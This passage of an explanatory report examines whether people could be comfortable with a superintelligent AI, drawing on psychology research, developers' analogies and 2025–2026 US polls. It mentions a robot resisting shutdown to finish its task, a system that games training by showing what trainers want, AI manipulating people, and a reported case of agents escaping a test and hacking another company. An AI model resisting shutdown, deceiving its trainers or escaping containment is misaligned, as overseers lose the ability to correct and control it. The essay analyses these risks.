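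Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found the opposite in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020), where people who worried more about automation tended to be more hostile to immigrants. Different kinds of threat could explain the disagreement. A robot that challenges people's identity may remind them of what they share, but a robot that takes their jobs leaves them competing for the jobs that remain. A superintelligence could pose both threats. Even if it brought people closer together, they would not necessarily be comfortable with it, since people often feel close because they are frightened of the same thing.

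### Whether people would get used to it

People are bad at predicting how long they will be unhappy. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked young academics how they would feel in the years after a decision on tenure, a permanent university job. The academics expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years. But former colleagues who had been refused tenure were about as happy as those who had got it. Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found similar errors about elections, football matches and the end of love affairs. They argued that people concentrate on the bad event, forget everything else in their lives, and don't realise how good they are at finding reasons to feel better.

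People who try to imagine life with a superintelligence could easily make the same mistakes. They may picture themselves brooding about their inferiority and forget that their friends, their meals and the weather would also affect how they felt. The volunteers who read about AI and then decided that love and morality were what really made people human may already have begun to find reasons to feel better.

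However, some of the evidence for these mistaken forecasts is weaker than it looks. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that researchers often ask people to predict their feelings about an event but later ask them how they feel in general. A man who was refused tenure might be happy most of the time and still feel terrible whenever he thinks about it. Similarly, someone who is usually cheerful but occasionally dreads a superior machine would not quite be comfortable with it.

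People also fail to get used to some things. In a 2004 study that followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for fifteen years, Richard Lucas and colleagues found that those who lost their jobs became less satisfied with their lives and, on average, did not fully recover even after finding new work. In a study published in 1982, Neil Weinstein interviewed people who lived near a new American highway four months after it opened and again a year later. The noise annoyed them as much at the second interview as at the first, and they had become more pessimistic about ever adjusting to it.

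A superior machine could resemble any of these cases. If it only took away humanity's rank, it might be like being denied tenure, which hurts people's pride but leaves them with other things to do. If it took their jobs, the German results would be a better guide. If it kept improving and upsetting people's plans, as AI has done to mathematicians in 2026, it might be more like the highway. Wilson and Gilbert have argued that people get over events partly by explaining them, so people might take longer to get used to a machine whose decisions they could not explain.

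Believing that a loss is permanent can help people adjust to it. Dylan Smith and colleagues studied patients whose surgeons had rerouted their bowels through an opening in the abdomen (*Happily Hopeless*, 2009). Over the following months, patients who knew the change was permanent became more satisfied with their lives, while those who could expect another operation to reverse it did not. People might likewise become more comfortable with a superintelligence once they were convinced they could never regain control. The patients who adjusted had nothing to gain from holding out, because no surgeon could reverse their operation. But people who wrongly believed they could no longer switch off a machine would feel better for giving up and lose their chance to switch it off.

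## What AI developers and researchers say about living with something smarter

The volunteers in those experiments had a few minutes to think about machines that surpass people, whereas AI developers and researchers have had years. Since 2023, many of these developers and researchers have said publicly what they expect life with a superintelligence to be like, usually by comparing it to a familiar relationship, such as having clever employees, a mother or an heir.

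In most of these relationships, something keeps the stronger party kind or obedient. An employee who ignores instructions may lose her job, and evolution made most mothers care about their babies. The comparisons are a good reason for comfort only if something would also keep an AI system kind or obedient.

### Clever staff

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company. He told students in Madras that future AI would be like "a staff of really smart people", and that nobody should feel threatened by this, since he works with people smarter than himself (Shaastra, *The future of AI is not LLMs*, 2024). In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he predicts that "everyone is going to be a boss", and that they would need a sense of strategy and direction but less skill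 at managing people.

LeCun isn't worried that AI will take over, because he thinks intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he accepts that AI will eventually surpass people in every domain, but expects people to keep setting its goals. He points out that the smartest person in a company is often not the boss.

He is right that plenty of brilliant people don't want to run anything. But a machine could resist control without wanting to dominate. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. A human assistant would have the same reason, but she also cares about many other things and wouldn't fight her employer over a cup of coffee. So even a machine without ambition is safe only if it is willing to let people stop it.

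Employers don't rely on their employees' modesty either. Employees need their salaries, can go to prison for fraud, and work beside colleagues who are clever enough to catch them. Even so, Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 because its managers in London didn't understand what their trader Nick Leeson was doing in Singapore. Leeson was no genius, but he only had to know more about his trades than his managers did.

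An AI system doesn't need a salary or fear prison, but its developers can switch it off or retrain it. That gives them more power than any employer has over an employee, though they first have to notice that something is wrong. In a LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*, LeCun proposes to "hardwire" AI systems so that they can only act to achieve the objectives people give them, within certain guardrails. The most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists more specific ones, such as not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

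AI staff with these guardrails would be safer than human staff, if somebody could build them. The rule about the knife is fairly clear, but it is much less clear what submission to humans requires when the humans disagree, or when a man asks for something that will ruin him and empathy would mean refusing. LeCun is also describing a different kind of machine from the ones companies now sell. He told Shaastra in 2024 that large language models lack the architecture for intelligent behaviour, a claim that Claude's work in mathematics has since made harder to defend. If large language models reach superintelligence before his kind of machine does, his guardrails may not be available when people need them.

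### Mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks LeCun's comparison of AI to staff is a mistake. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as calling for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants". He argues that people can dismiss an assistant but not their mother.

Hinton doubts that people could fire a superintelligence, even one they called an assistant. He has suggested that it could control people as easily as an adult can control a three-year-old by offering sweets. If so, people would be unable to dismiss it when they most needed to, and their safety would depend on whether it cared about them.

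Hinton first made the proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that he wanted technology companies to give their models "maternal instincts" so that they would protect people instead of seeing them as a threat. According to illuminem, he told the audience that the only workable example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

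A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own instincts, but Hinton argued that most AIs with a maternal instinct toward people wouldn't want to remove it, because they wouldn't want people to die. This seems a good argument. If someone offered a mother a pill that would make her stop loving her children, she would refuse it because she loves them now. But the argument only explains why a maternal instinct might last once a machine had one, and Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to give it one.

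Evolution shaped maternal care over millions of years, because mothers who neglected their young left fewer descendants. Developers can reward an AI system for caring behaviour, but a system that only predicted what its trainers wanted to see would earn the same rewards. The natural instinct is also conditional. Hamsters sometimes eat their young, and people have abandoned newborns during famines.

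LeCun described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own, but the two conflict over who would be in charge. LeCun's AI would submit to people, while Hinton's motherly AI would sometimes have to overrule them for their own good, as a mother does when she stops her toddler from living on sweets. Unlike human children, people would never grow up to be the AI's equals. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton for a related reason, saying that people should keep their dignity and agency.

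Hinton's proposal that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her baby could give people good reason to be comfortable without making them comfortable, at least those who can remember being independent. A baby doesn't mind that its mother makes all its decisions, but a man of forty who still lives with his mother may love her, trust her completely and long to move out.

Sam Altman has also considered the comparison with a parent. In a September 2025 interview in Berlin, published as *When Sam Altman Predicts a ‘Superintelligence’ Might Arrive* (2025), he said he didn't think AI would treat people like ants. He recalled that Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had hoped it would treat humanity like a loving parent, which Altman called a beautiful way of putting it. But he added that to ask how AI would treat people is to think of it too much as a person. He expected AI to be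 an extremely capable tool that could do harm through side effects nobody foresaw, so developers would have to align it with human values.

Altman's worry about side effects is much like Hawking's about the anthill, and calling the machine a tool doesn't remove it. His answer depends on whether alignment works. He may also have been thinking of a less capable machine than Hinton was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quotes Altman as saying that AI will start to feel like superintelligence once it makes scientific discoveries that humans can't make alone.

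### Life much as before

More often, Altman has predicted that people will get used to superintelligence. In interviews in 2025 he said that children born now will never be smarter than AI and will think nothing of it, because they will never have known anything else. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, he told the comedian Theo Von that his own child would probably not go to college, and that human connections would become more precious in a world full of advanced technology. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) he wrote that the approach of superintelligence had so far been much less weird than one might expect, and that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

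Altman is probably right that the children would be comfortable with a superior machine, since they would have no pride in human superiority to lose. But children also get used to dictators and polluted air, so getting used to the machine wouldn't show that their comfort was justified.

The essay also gives little reason to think that the machines would leave the families and lakes alone. *Thanks For the Memos*, a critical commentary on it, complains that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be. *On Altman's interview with Theo Von* reports him saying that the companies might be racing towards a system smarter than all of humanity combined. If they succeeded, whether life stayed ordinary would depend on that system.

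In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Cowen, 2025), Altman is more worried about AI that persuades people by accident than about AI that takes over on purpose. If most of the world talked to the same model every day, it might gradually change what people believe without anyone intending it. People would not feel they had lost anything, and would go on with their ordinary lives. By September 2026 Altman's tone was darker. In *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (Axios, 2026), he promises much more capable models soon and says they will be "sobering for everybody".

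### Pets and servants

Elon Musk has said for more than a decade that a superintelligence would treat people like pet Labradors, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He means it as a warning, whereas Shannon seemed cheerful when he compared people's future to that of dogs. Musk wants people to link their brains to computers to keep up, and he owns a company that makes brain implants.

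Labradors live well because people like them, and people like them because breeders spent generations choosing dogs that made good company. People have not been bred to appeal to machines. Developers could try to train machines to be fond of people, but they would face the same difficulty as with Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts. Even owners who love their dogs decide whether the animals may breed and when a sick one should die.

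In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), the economist Noah Smith recalled that his pet rabbit had bitten his finger while trying to move a towel. He put a plaster on it, and reflected that a tiger making the same mistake would have killed him. People generally keep pets that are smaller and weaker than themselves, so that they can train them and hold them down if necessary. Smith argued that people have never had to apply this rule to intelligence, because nothing on Earth was more intelligent than they were, but that now "we'll all be sleeping next to a tiger".

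The rabbit's good nature didn't prevent the bite. Smith was safe because the rabbit is weak, so his example applies even to an AI system that wishes people well. The example is less convincing about how often accidents would happen, because a superintelligence, unlike a tiger, would understand how fragile people are. It could probably be much more careful than a tiger or a rabbit, if it wanted to.

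Gregory Stock, a biophysicist and writer, thinks people would be safe because they are useful. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (Stock, 2026), an extract from his book about growing up with AI, he argues that machines and people have little to fight over. People need the thin, wet surface of the earth, while water is bad for machines, which would do best in space. He jokingly imagines a fairly dim AI working out how to get people to work for it. It decides to convince them that it is serving them, and to have them build power stations, chip factories and data centres, dig up rare earths and carry recording devices everywhere, all of which people already do.

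People do it for wages, profit and convenience, so at present they are serving one another and a few large companies. The more serious problem is that servants are safe only while their master needs them. In Stock's story, people spend the next century building robots and training them to do everything people do. The AI could then get rid of people by switching itself off without warning, once they depended on it for everything. Stock doesn't believe in such doomsday scenarios and thinks an AI would have no motive for this one, but if people were still safe by then, it would not be because the AI needed them.

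Stock's claim that machines would prefer space is also doubtful. A vacuum carries no heat away, so a computer in space can cool itself only by radiation. Companies build nearly all their data centres on the ground, where many compete with people for water and electricity. Stock may be right about machines two hundred years from now, but people will have to share the earth with them until then.

The servants in Stock's story would feel perfectly comfortable because they believe they are the masters. He offers their situation as reassurance, but it also fits people whom a machine has outsmarted.

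### Successors

The Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should prepare for machines to succeed them and should welcome it. He would not ask a superintelligence to look after people or serve them. Sutton shared the Turing Award for developing reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards.

Sutton gave his reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that humanity can't agree to stop because nobody governs it as a whole. He also said that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He concluded that succession by machines or machine-enhanced people is inevitable. He thought people could choose whether to see the machines as their offspring and be proud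 of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

His argument has weak points. Governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals without a world government, though no company expected those chemicals to make it the most powerful in history. LeCun would deny that the most intelligent beings end up with the most power. And even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good, since death is also inevitable and most people don't celebrate it.

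Sutton's view makes it unusually easy to be comfortable, because it doesn't require the machines to be kind. Someone who cares most about the growth of intelligence in the universe gets what they want even if people fare badly. Moravec's ageing parents, who fade away while their robot children prosper, find comfort in the same way. Larry Page, a founder of Google, seems to have held a similar view. Musk says Page once called him a speciesist for putting humans first.

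Daniel Faggella, an American writer on AI, argues that people should not build a superintelligence unless it would be a "worthy successor", with so much capability and moral value that they would gladly let it determine the future. A machine that felt nothing would presumably fail this test, however capable it was. Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine feels anything, so anyone who takes the condition seriously can't yet be comfortable with being succeeded by one.

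### Hofstadter's distress

Douglas Hofstadter also expects successors, and the thought makes him miserable. He is a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), and he was long one of the best-known doubters of machine intelligence. In a 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that people might soon find AI as incomprehensible as cockroaches find people. He called this terrifying and said that he hated it, thought about it every day, and hadn't felt so depressed for a very long time.

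Hofstadter learned to program as a teenager around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. He concluded that machines as flexible as the human mind were hundreds of years away. Then machines won at chess and Go, learned to translate, and began to write poetry. He described the collapse of his beliefs as traumatic.

In the same conversation, published by the interviewer, Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, he explained why he couldn't dismiss chatbots as mere machinery. He thought symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world, as chatbots' words increasingly did. If the words had meaning, there were ideas behind them, and ideas implied thinking and therefore some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and admitted that nobody knew how far down it chatbots had gone. ChatGPT had recently given him a false proof that every number of the form 3*n*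 + 1 is odd, although 4 has that form and is even.

The last steps are the weakest, since a system might think without being conscious. But Hofstadter's distress didn't depend on them. He felt inferior because the machines knew far more and worked far faster than people, who forget things and contradict themselves. He thought AI could conceivably destroy humanity, but he was also appalled that it might only make humanity insignificant. He is perhaps the clearest modern example of the suffering Turing expected people to feel at losing their rank.

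Hofstadter said it almost felt as if people deserved to be eclipsed because they are so imperfect. This doesn't follow, since a man with a bad memory doesn't deserve to lose his place to someone with a good one. He also said the change might be acceptable if it took hundreds of years. People would end up in the same position either way, so part of his distress must come from the speed, and from having believed something else for most of his life. Altman's prediction about children fits this, because someone born in 2023 has no such beliefs to give up.

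Some people who build AI share the feeling. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us*, Olson quotes an Anthropic engineer who said that on days when everything works well, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters". The engineer felt this way despite having a well-paid job at one of the world's most successful companies and AI that followed instructions.

### Refusing a handover

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous uses of technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Hinton signed it two months after recommending AI mothers. The two positions were consistent, because he didn't think anybody knew how to make an AI mother.

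Some developers oppose handing society over to AI but do not endorse a ban. On 22 November 2026, two days after the announcement of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote in an essay that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, but he strongly believed that AI could give everyone more agency if the industry left its "default path". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the essay at length.

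The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that Wang doesn't say whether his own company is on the default path. The next day, in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. He added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving customers rather than on having AI improve itself. Doing so might slow development, but serving customers is also how such companies make money. Others thought much more was necessary. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang's essay by calling for a ban on superintelligence.

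Three days after Wang's essay, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would and should safely hand over authority to AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources, and says Anthropic disputed it. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that expecting a handover is very common among people who work on AI safety, though they don't all think it would be good.

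Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reproduces. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but argued that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". His position is close to Estlund's view that knowing better doesn't give anyone authority over others.

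Amodei distinguished governing the world from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He had mixed views about how many tasks people should automate. He favoured caution about letting AI build its own successors, and expected people to want to keep doing some things themselves even if AI could do them better.

The distinction is clear at the extremes but less so in between. A hospital might let an AI system choose drug doses, then assign beds, then draw up the budget, each of which it does better than the staff. After ten years the hospital's board may still vote on the budget but no longer be able to judge it, even though nobody decided to hand over the hospital. Amodei acknowledged many hard cases and no easy answers. A refusal to hand over power would therefore have to cover small decisions as well as the large one, and developers who sell automation earn money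 from the small ones.

### Who gains from ease and from alarm

Amodei accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control for commercial and political reasons while selling much the same products as Anthropic. His rivals could reply that he has a commercial interest too. Olson reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, although Evan Hubinger, one of its senior safety researchers, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

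A company that sells AI benefits when customers and politicians are calm. When LeCun was still at Meta, he dismissed fears about AI's future as "complete B.S.", and PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us* remarked that one would expect this from a company with so much at stake. But alarm can also help to sell AI, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. Alarm may also lead to regulations that only large companies can afford. Writers benefit from public interest too, and both Smith and Stock put part of their argument behind a paywall.

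None of this shows that any of them is wrong or insincere. LeCun's view of intelligence and dominance would be just as good or bad if he had never worked for Meta. But listeners who can't judge the arguments themselves have some reason to give more weight to people who gave something up to voice their opinions. Hinton sold his company to Google and worked there for ten years, then left in 2023 to speak more freely about the risks. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, saying that his employer and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives.

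## What the public says about AI smarter than people

Pollsters asked the public many questions about AI in 2025 and 2026, mostly in the United States, but none of the polls discussed here included a question about how comfortable people would be with being less intelligent than a machine. The closest questions are about loss of rank (whether AI already thinks better than people), loss of control (who should make decisions) and fear of harm (whether AI will do harm). A person's answer to one of these is a poor guide to their answers to the others. A woman might think that AI reasons better than she does, insist that a person decide on her mortgage, and expect no great harm from AI.

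### Whether AI thinks better than people

The most direct question about how AI compares with people comes from YouGov, which asked 1,110 American adult citizens between 16 and 20 July 2026 whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. Of the respondents, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. The four-point gap between "better" and "worse" is too small to mean much in a sample of this size.

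YouGov also asked how AI's thinking compares with that of particular kinds of people. For the average college professor, 30% said AI thinks better and 29% said it thinks worse. For the average toddler, "better" led "worse" by 45 points, which means that at least 27% did not say AI thinks better. Some of them were presumably unsure, and others may believe that thinking requires an understanding that toddlers have and machines lack.

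The answers also depended on what people thought of the person or group being compared with AI. Fifty-two percent said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump and 19% said it was worse, which may reflect their opinion of Trump more than their opinion of AI. Joe Biden did about as badly. AI led people in general by four points, but it led Democrats by 13 and Republicans by 15, because members of each party have a low opinion of the other.

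YouGov also asked people to compare AI with themselves, and again more put AI ahead than behind. This is surprising, since people tend to rate themselves above average at most things they value. It suggests that many can admit to a stranger that a machine thinks better than they do, though YouGov didn't ask whether this bothered them.

People's opinion of AI also varies by task. In YouGov's July poll, 44% thought AI better than humans at questions that need factual knowledge, and 18% thought it worse. For questions that need creativity, 25% thought it better and 37% thought it worse. In an earlier YouGov poll comparing AI with professionals, 42% thought AI better at translating and 22% thought it worse, but for scientific research only 24% thought it better and 39% thought it worse. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that more people now think AI does jobs such as driving or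 giving medical advice about as well as a person, but the share who think it does them better has hardly changed. YouGov's July poll came before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September, so it can't show whether the news from mathematics has changed anyone's mind.

Many people may still feel that machines lack what matters most. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* describes a poll from around June 2026 in which 83% agreed that AI does not know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. The statement was adapted from an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, though the pollsters didn't say whose it was. People who take comfort in this difference could still do so even if they accepted that machines were better at every other kind of thinking.

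*U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring identity threat. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, 64.4% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". Some of these people may have been worried about what makes humanity special, but others may only have meant that they can't tell a chatbot's writing from a person's, or a fake video from a real one.

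### Human-level and superhuman AI

If people mind being outranked by AI, they should object more to an AI that surpasses everyone than to one that only matches experts. The Future of Life Institute, which published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, sponsored a survey that compared the two. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the results for 2,000 American adults, interviewed between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

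All respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" would pursue complex goals on its own and perform as well as skilled human experts at many tasks. "Superhuman AI" would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. One example of its abilities was planning that can "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations".

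Fifty-six percent rejected developing expert-level AI under current conditions, and 64% rejected developing superhuman AI. Both figures include people who thought the technology should never be developed and people who would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 30% said never. The other 34% would presumably accept it if they were satisfied that it was safe, so they don't seem to object to machines being far more intelligent than they are.

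The same people answered both questions, so the eight-point difference can't be due to differences between samples. But it doesn't measure how much people mind being surpassed, because the two descriptions differed in other ways. In the descriptions, critics warned of "significant risks" from expert-level AI and "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. The superhuman systems could also improve themselves, and the description said they might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Someone could have objected to the speed or the danger without minding being surpassed.

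The difference is also a net figure. Most of those who rejected superhuman AI had also rejected expert-level AI, but 18% had not. They make up only about 12% of all adults, and they began to object at the point where machines would overtake the best people. Given the net difference, perhaps 3% or 4% of adults must have gone the other way, rejecting expert-level AI but not superhuman AI.

Some of the published figures don't fit together. Bryson Gillette divided respondents into three groups by their scores on a quiz about what AI can do. Between expert-level and superhuman AI, rejection rose from 71% to 72% among the best informed, from 58% to 64% in the middle group and from 45% to 49% among the least informed. Weighting the groups by size gives about 59% for expert-level AI and 64% for superhuman AI, a difference of less than five points. The quiz also covered whether AI can deceive people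 and act to avoid being shut down. People who knew about these dangers scored higher, so high scorers were warier, as would be expected.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and a large majority against current development helps its case. The survey told people there was controversy and asked about benefits such as ending disease as well as dangers such as human extinction, so it wasn't crudely slanted. But few respondents can have had a settled opinion about machines that don't exist yet, and people without one are easily swayed by the description they are given.

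In early September 2023, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours restrictions on AI, had YouGov survey 1,118 Americans. According to Vox, 63% of voters said that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. This is close to the 64% from 2025, but the two figures don't show that opinion stayed the same, because the 2023 question was about the purpose of regulation, and many of the people who rejected superhuman AI in 2025 would have allowed it on conditions.

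### Who should make the decisions

Americans agree more on keeping AI under human control than on whether it should be smarter than people. In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, AP reports. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed. But it is easy to call something important, and about as many people said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told AP that he didn't know where AI would end up and could do nothing to control it.

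Poll questions reveal more when people have to give something up for human control. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults to suppose that an AI tool had been proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. In that case, 81% wanted to rely on both, 14% on the human alone, even though this meant a less accurate reading, and 3% on the AI alone.

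Wanting both the doctor and the machine may be sensible. A doctor who is worse than the machine overall could still catch some of its mistakes, and respondents weren't told how accurate the two would be together. But a doctor who overruled the machine whenever they disagreed would make the results worse, and people who wanted both might have wanted the doctor to make the final decision.

Quinnipiac also found that 80% of respondents would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules, while 15% would be willing. The question didn't describe the program as more intelligent than a human boss, so some respondents may have imagined a program that would manage badly.

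Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports similar reluctance among 5,154 adults surveyed online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% said AI shouldn't be used at all. Some would let it assist, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

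These answers fit Estlund's view that knowing better doesn't make anyone boss, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people don't think AI knows better. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026, 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. Only Quinnipiac's question about scans rules out the simpler explanation, and only for respondents who accepted the proof they were asked to assume.

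People can also lose control through dependence, without anyone taking it from them. In October 2026, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a poll with the *Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 62% saw a high risk of people "losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI". Majorities in both parties agreed, as did 67% of people under 50. Similarly, a patient may follow his cardiologist's advice for so long that he can no longer tell when to leave that doctor. A more trivial example is a driver who can't find her way home without satellite navigation, which isn't very intelligent. A superintelligence would probably make such dependence worse, but people could become dependent without one.

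### Fear of harm

Several pollsters asked about harm in September 2026, while AI was constantly in the news. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, without either company knowing at first. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the danger AI posed to humanity, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Of those polled, 69% had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, and 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

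Much of this fear is about other people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The majority's view is close to that of Kasparov, who thinks people still have a monopoly on evil.

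The share of Americans who fear for humanity's survival depends heavily on how pollsters word the question. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the figures from a survey by the research firm Public First for Politico. The American magazine The Argument (2026) polled registered voters before the July hack. The table compares these two surveys with the polls by Quinnipiac and ABC News.

| Source and dates (2026) | Respondents | What they said | Share |
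|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| ABC News, published 21 October | American adults | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| The Blaze, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant risk that it will | 37% |
| The Blaze, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | As above, or there is a moderate risk | 63% |
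| Quinnipiac University Poll, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

These figures are consistent. Someone who thinks there is a one in twenty chance of extinction would probably tell Quinnipiac that they were concerned, and could truthfully tell The Argument that they thought extinction unlikely. Roughly a third of Americans seem to think the danger is high, and many more take it seriously. The 37% includes the 17% of people in the Politico survey who said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

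The events of the summer seem to have changed opinion surprisingly little. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could be chance. The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a poll published in May of that year in which most Americans already believed that AI could threaten civilisation.

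Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has the best record of how feelings about AI have changed. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% in August 2023. It was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. AI improved greatly between August 2023 and June 2026, but Americans as a whole seem neither to have got used to it nor to have become more worried.

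However, Pew's question could miss changes in how concerned people are. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now terrified would have given the same answer both times, as would someone who had calmed down a little but was still more concerned than excited.

People can also believe something terrible is likely without doing much about it. In The Argument's poll, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI. The magazine's Lakshya Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. Others may feel as helpless as Theusch, or may have answered "likely" without really believing it.

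The poll measured what people want politicians to deal with, so it doesn't show that these voters are comfortable with AI. A mother can be frightened of AI and still put the rent and her son's asthma first, because she can do something about those. People can also worry about a problem that they don't expect any politician to solve.

### Age, party, religion and country

Young adults rate AI's abilities more highly than older adults do, but they are also more likely to think it harmful. In YouGov's poll from around June, 48% of adults under 45 thought AI was at least as good as humans at reasoning and thinking, compared with 31% of those aged 45 and over. ABC News reports that 65% of people under 30 say AI is bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 or over. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in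 2026. Sam Altman expects children born now to find it normal to be less intelligent than AI. Today's young adults are older than that, but many of them encountered ChatGPT at school or in their first jobs, and their views so far don't support his prediction.

Worry about jobs may be one reason. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of adults born after 1996 thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, compared with 57% of those born before 1946. A 22-year-old who can't find a first job has reason to resent AI even if she doesn't mind that it is smarter than she is. Growing up with machines smarter than they are might still spare people wounded pride, as Altman expects, but it would not protect them from competition for jobs.

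The evidence about age is mixed. CBS News found that views of AI didn't closely follow age, and Bryson Gillette found that people who rejected current development of expert-level or superhuman AI tended to be older. The Bryson Gillette survey was from 2025, before Gallup recorded its largest rise in pessimism among young people. It was also about future systems, so young people may dislike how AI affects them now and still be more open than older people to developing it further.

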